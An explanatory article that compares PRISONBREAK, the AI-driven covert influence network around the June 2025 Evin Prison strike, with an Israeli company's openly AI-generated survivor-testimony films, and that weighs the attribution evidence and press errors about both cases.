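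In August the network shared a music video with AI-made likenesses of three singers who had all been imprisoned for supporting the 2022 protests. The video turned the protest song "Baraye" into a direct call for revolution. A court had sentenced one of them, Toomaj Salehi, to death in 2024, but the sentence was overturned. All three still lived in Iran, so the forgery could have put them in danger.

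Most of this content reached few people. The music video had 466 views on YouTube when the researchers checked. Some posts got tens of thousands of views after the operators shared them in large discussion groups on X and possibly paid for promotion.

### Evin Prison, 23 June 2025

The researchers' account of the day Israel bombed Evin Prison runs almost minute by minute.

| Tehran time | Event |
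|---|---|
| 11:17 | First Israeli strikes, according to Human Rights Watch |
| 11:52 | First PRISONBREAK post about an explosion at the prison |
| 12:05 | Another PRISONBREAK account posts the deepfake of a strike on the entrance |
| 12:06 | Earliest apparently genuine video of the damage that the researchers found on X |
| 12:09 | A separate account, @TelAviv_Tehran, posts an AI-generated video of the prison burning |
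| 12:18 | Last strikes |
| 12:36 | PRISONBREAK accounts begin telling people to go to the prison and free the inmates |

International news outlets republished the deepfake as real before BBC Persian identified it as fake. Between 12:09 and 12:33, other accounts in the network claimed to have heard the explosions, and later posted that the area was safe. Anyone who believed them would have set out for a building that Israel had bombed less than 20 minutes earlier. The attack killed 80 people, according to Iranian authorities.

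Almost nobody responded to these calls, but one post drew 46,000 views and more than 3,500 likes. It came from the account that had published the deepfake and carried a second, professionally edited video that combined AI-generated pictures with apparently real footage of Iranian officers abusing detainees. IBTimes UK confuses the two videos, attributing the second video's audience to the deepfake and saying the deepfake was released at 11:52, when the network had posted only text. The network failed to bring a crowd to Evin, and Iranian security forces took control of the area that afternoon.

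### Who ran PRISONBREAK

To work out who was responsible, the researchers used analysis of competing hypotheses, a method from intelligence work. An analyst lists the suspects and the evidence, then marks whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each suspect. Evidence that fits every suspect doesn't help choose between them, so evidence against a suspect matters most.

Fittarelli and colleagues used ten pieces of evidence to compare the Israeli government, acting directly or through a contractor, with the American government and with any other government. All ten fitted Israel. Three fitted the United States, one counted against it, and six could go either way. For any other government, three fitted, five counted against it, and two could go either way.

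The ten pieces of evidence vary greatly in value. Good Persian and skill with AI are consistent with all three possible culprits. The working hours fit Israel, but Iraq and Saudi Arabia share Israel's time for much of the year. Israel's foreign minister, Gideon Sa'ar, reposted the deepfake about an hour after it appeared and never retracted it. Journalists with no connection to the operation also believed the video was real, which weakens the repost as evidence.

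The best evidence is the timing of the Evin deepfake. It showed a hit on the entrance a minute before the earliest real footage that the researchers could find. A photograph in CyberScoop's *Researchers say Israeli government likely behind AI-generated disinfo campaign in Iran* shows that the strikes did destroy the main entrance, so the operators depicted the right part of the prison very early. Someone in Tehran could have told them where the bombs had fallen, and a fast team might have made the clip in the 48 minutes after the first strike. The researchers concede that professionals could have worked that quickly, but they think advance knowledge is more likely. The network's posts also kept pace with Israel's attacks on other days of the war, which supports their view.

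The researchers rated the likelihood of Israeli responsibility as high, of American responsibility as medium-high, and of any other government's as low. These labels are better read as a ranking than as probabilities, since two rival explanations cannot both be more likely than not. The researchers also say they "cannot conclusively attribute" the network because X withholds the account data that might identify its operators.

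The comparison leaves out private groups. Ynet's *How an alleged Israeli AI influence campaign attempted to ignite revolution* says the researchers also raised the possibility that Iranian opponents of the government ran the network, or that Iranian intelligence ran it to trap dissidents. Neither possibility appears in the published report, which rules out Iran as the operator because it was the network's target. An exile group would have had the language skills and the motive, but it would probably have needed advance notice of the strike.

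The Israeli embassy in Washington did not immediately answer CyberScoop's request for comment. In May 2026, News Times' *Israeli outlet owned by top Trump donor reveals Mossad influence operations* relayed a report that a branch of Israel's foreign intelligence service had built a "poison machine" of fictitious social media accounts before operations against Iran. This account is second-hand and its description could fit many networks, but it makes Israeli responsibility for PRISONBREAK somewhat more plausible.

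### The company's absence from the report

The names Generative AI for Good, Mlamdovsky Somech and Hearing Their Voices do not appear anywhere in the Citizen Lab report, including its notes and list of accounts. The researchers mention two Israeli firms, Team Jorge and Archimedes Group, as past sellers of covert influence campaigns, but do not accuse either of running PRISONBREAK.

The company's absence from the report does not clear the company, because the researchers never identified the contractor they thought might be involved, and Hearing Their Voices launched two months after they published. But the researchers reported no connection to the company either, so the report is not evidence against it.

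### How the two cases compare

The PRISONBREAK column is based on Citizen Lab's findings. The other column combines the company's account with press reports and event documents about the project.

| | PRISONBREAK | Hearing Their Voices |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Invented Iranian citizens; operators unknown | A named company, founder and partners |
| Audience | Persian speakers, above all in Iran | UN delegates, campaigners and the foreign public |
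| Content | Calls to revolt, war clips, forged news reports | Testimony about sexual violence in several conflicts |
| Use of real people | Stolen photographs; deepfakes of three singers | Consenting survivors, according to the company; Maral unconfirmed |
| Disclosure of AI | Generally none; fakes posted as real footage | Announced; any label in Maral's video undocumented |
| Distribution | Fake accounts, discussion groups on X, possibly paid promotion | UN events, a public website, the press |
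| Timing | Posts during and within an hour of an airstrike | Maral's video nine days into a war, during a UN session |
| Evidence of state direction | Indirect but substantial | None published |

The clearest difference between Generative AI for Good and PRISONBREAK is that Generative AI for Good identifies itself. PRISONBREAK's operators posed as ordinary Iranians, and nobody could hold them to account. Generative AI for Good keeps its witnesses anonymous but puts its name on its films and lists its partners, who can question it and withdraw their support. This does not rule out help from the Israeli state, because a government can also work openly. News Times describes the Israeli intelligence branch distributing pictures of supposed agents inside Iran. Israeli media took this for ordinary publicity, but a source later called it an influence operation.

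The audiences suggest different aims. Writing in Persian suits an effort to get Iranians to storm a prison, while showing a film at the UN suits an effort to get diplomats to condemn Iran. The Israeli government could have reasons to want both, but campaigners with no link to it also take testimony to the UN to reach diplomats.

The testimony videos and PRISONBREAK's videos both focus on the cruelty of Iran's security forces and combine synthetic images with real footage, as the second Evin video did. This similarity is weak evidence that the same people made them, because the abuses are well documented and documentary-makers often illustrate interviews with other footage.

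PRISONBREAK and the company differ in their **use of real people**, which matters for the charge of fabrication. PRISONBREAK took the faces of known singers and gave them a song they had not recorded. The company says the words are Maral's and that software generated the face. If that is true, PRISONBREAK exposed people to punishment for something they never said, while the company hid the identity of a woman who did speak. If Maral is invented, that difference disappears, and the comparison cannot show whether she is real.

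Unlike PRISONBREAK, the company discloses its use of AI, but so does at least one account around PRISONBREAK. @TelAviv_Tehran, which calls for closeness between Israelis and Iranians and for an uprising in Iran, features a female Iranian reporter called Sarina and states that she is AI-generated. Fittarelli and colleagues concluded with medium confidence that this account and PRISONBREAK were at least partly coordinated. An openly AI-generated Iranian woman has therefore probably featured in a campaign connected with a covert one. Sarina is the closest parallel to Maral's video in the report, although nobody presents her as a real witness.

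The researchers also found evidence linking @TelAviv_Tehran to PRISONBREAK. They examined 83 of the 163 accounts that had reposted one of its posts. Seventy looked like accounts that sell engagement, and all 70 had also shared PRISONBREAK posts. Two unrelated customers could have hired the same seller, so this overlap alone would be weak evidence. But @TelAviv_Tehran also shared several of PRISONBREAK's videos, and it posted its own clip of the burning prison four minutes after the deepfake. No one appears to have published evidence of a similar overlap in distribution between PRISONBREAK and Generative AI for Good.

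The timing of Maral's video is much weaker evidence of foreknowledge than the timing of the Evin posts, which appeared while a secret operation was under way. By 9 March 2026 the war was public knowledge, so the company needed no inside information to release a film about Iran during it.

### The campaign for Reza Pahlavi

On 3 October 2025, the day after Citizen Lab's report, Haaretz and TheMarker published their investigation of the campaign for Reza Pahlavi, which also used fake Persian-speaking accounts. Dawn's *Israel funded campaigns pushing for return of monarchy in Iran* (2025) reports that the campaign operated from Israel and that a private entity with government support paid for it. To Vima likewise calls the Israeli funding indirect.

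Five sources with direct knowledge of the project told the newspapers that native Persian speakers were recruited to run fake accounts on X and Instagram, with AI tools to help write the messages. Some of those involved felt pressured to also promote Gila Gamliel, the Israeli minister who had hosted Pahlavi in 2023. One AI-generated video showed Pahlavi walking through a "free Tehran" with Gamliel and the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. It drew a huge audience, much of it probably artificial.

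Raz Zimmt, of the Institute for National Security Studies in Tel Aviv, told the newspapers that promoting Pahlavi supported the Iranian leadership's claim that Israel and America want a client king in Tehran.

Dawn describes "traces of crossover" with PRISONBREAK. Some PRISONBREAK accounts used a hashtag calling Pahlavi king and shared his speeches, but real monarchists do the same, so this is weak evidence of a connection. L'Orient Today's *Israel reportedly funded campaign to restore Tehran's monarchy* treats the two networks as more or less one and links every fake account to @TelAviv_Tehran. Citizen Lab's findings do not support that, since its researchers placed @TelAviv_Tehran outside PRISONBREAK and were only moderately confident of any coordination.

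According to IBTimes UK, a fake account in the investigation that posed as an Iranian woman also had an Instagram page and a Telegram group, where it invited real Iranian women to "share your story in a safe space". This sounds very close to the work of Generative AI for Good, which also asks survivors for their stories.

IBTimes UK places this account in the Pahlavi campaign, but it may have belonged to PRISONBREAK. Citizen Lab's appendix lists a Telegram address containing the word "Womens", and the account that posted the Evin deepfake had linked to that address in its profile. IBTimes UK and Citizen Lab may be describing the same account, though neither confirms it.

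The resemblance would matter a great deal if a story from the Telegram group had ended up in one of the company's films, or if the same people had run both, but nobody has reported either. The wording is common, and women's organisations, journalists and human rights investigators all invite women to tell their stories somewhere safe. The company makes its invitation under its own name, so a woman who answers it can find out whom she is dealing with. A woman who wrote to the Telegram group would have been confiding in a fictitious person, and whoever read her message might have learned enough to identify her.

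The case shows that operators of fake accounts may collect true stories. So even if someone confirmed that Maral is real, it would still matter how she and the project found each other. She is less likely to have reached the project through the campaign's fake accounts, because her testimony concerns events after the newspapers exposed the campaign.

### The company's ties to public bodies

The company's critics refer to its "links" with the Israeli state, which could mean partnership, funding, commissioning or control. A partner lends its name, staff or premises to a joint activity. A funder pays some of the costs but may not influence the content. A client commissions a particular film and usually approves it. Control means being able to decide what the company publishes. An event programme can establish a partnership, but establishing any of the other three would require evidence such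 as accounts, a contract, instructions or testimony from insiders.

The Ministry of Diaspora Affairs, which also handles the Israeli government's work against antisemitism, was a partner in the company's Hack the Hate conference. The Jerusalem Post lists it alongside Microsoft, Bank Hapoalim, the World Zionist Organization and several others. Mlamdovsky Somech also went on an earlier mission to New York that the ministry organised with the Gesher Leadership Institute. Quds News Network is therefore right that she has collaborated with the ministry. The published record describes a partnership, but gives no sum of money and mentions no film that the ministry ordered.

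Critics have a reason to look harder at this ministry. In June 2024, three months before the conference, the New York Times reported that the ministry had allocated about $2 million to a covert campaign aimed at American lawmakers. DFRLab's *Online tool helps social media accounts amplify pro-Israel messages* (2024) reports that the Israeli marketing company Stoic ran the fake accounts. Meta removed hundreds of them, and OpenAI found that the campaign had used its tools to invent people. The minister, Amichai Chikli, denied the reports about the funding, according to Michigan Public's *How Israel tried to use AI to covertly sway Americans about Gaza* (2024).

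The ministry has reportedly used a private marketing firm to hide its own role. David Agranovich of Meta told CyberScoop that such firms sell this concealment to governments as part of their service. So Generative AI for Good's status as a private company doesn't show whether it works for the state. But Stoic's campaign came to light through fake accounts and a reported budget, and nobody has found either at Generative AI for Good. Sharing a partner with Stoic is not enough evidence that the company does the same kind of work.

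On the New York trip, Mlamdovsky Somech met Chen Shmilo, chief executive of the 8200 Alumni Association, and Hack the Hate grew out of that meeting. At the conference, Shmilo talked about "dual-use" technology, which has both civilian and military customers, and said that similar tools could help against disinformation and antisemitism. The association is a group of former soldiers, not the intelligence unit itself. Mlamdovsky Somech's work with it shows that she has ties to people close to Israeli intelligence, as many in the country's technology industry do, but not that the unit gave her company work or instructions.

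The NATO discussions of a "good deepfake", probably Listen to My Voice, gave the founder's work an audience, but nothing published shows that NATO ordered or paid for any of that work.

Public money reached at least one of the founder's projects. She told The Jerusalem Post that the public sector "helped sponsor" a campaign with 28 partners. This was probably Listen to My Voice, which had 28 partners according to the same article. Golden Drum's *Listen to my voice*, an entry for an advertising award, lists the campaign as pro bono work for a charity. Both descriptions can be true, because an agency can work for free while sponsors pay other costs. Neither source identifies the public body. Public bodies often sponsor campaigns against domestic violence, and this sponsorship would not mean that the state made a film about Iran five years later.

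The record contains even less evidence of such a connection for Hearing Their Voices. UNITAR's concept note lists 20 co-sponsors for the Geneva launch, one still to be confirmed, and none is an Israeli government body. The planned keynote speaker was Sheikh Muafak Tarif, who holds religious office as the spiritual leader of Israel's Druze. The documented technical help came from ElevenLabs, a private company, through its programme for social causes. However, no published document shows who paid for the films or what they cost.

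The choice of subjects in Geneva suited Israeli policy. The Jerusalem Post reports that the event presented evidence of sexual assaults on Druze women in southern Syria by militias backed by the Syrian government, and that AI had altered the faces of five survivors. Israel had bombed Syrian government forces that summer and said it was protecting the Druze. Three months later, Maral's video also suited Israel's case against Iran.

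The state may have steered the company's choice of subjects, or the founder may have chosen them because she shares the state's view of who Israel's enemies are. Her documented convictions are enough to explain the choices, since she had already argued in public that Israel should use AI to create "positive narratives". Secret direction remains possible. Haaretz and TheMarker described the hidden funding of the Pahlavi campaign based on accounts from five people who knew about it, but no insider has made a similar claim about Generative AI for Good.

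### One article, two stories

IBTimes UK connected the two cases by placing a line about Citizen Lab uncovering an "Israeli-linked AI operation" directly beneath its headline about an "Israeli-Linked Project". Readers would naturally assume that Citizen Lab had uncovered the project in the headline.

The article then embeds Abier's post in its account of the Evin deepfake, between the sentence about the 11:52 post and the one about 12:05, without explaining why. It names no shared account, employee, payment or video, and quotes no researcher who connects the company with the network.

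It also overstates how certain the attribution of PRISONBREAK is. Its opening paragraph reports Citizen Lab's attribution correctly, but its final paragraph describes the operation as "one of the first confirmed examples" of a state using such tools against civilians during a war. Citizen Lab had confirmed that the accounts were fake and coordinated, but not who ran them.
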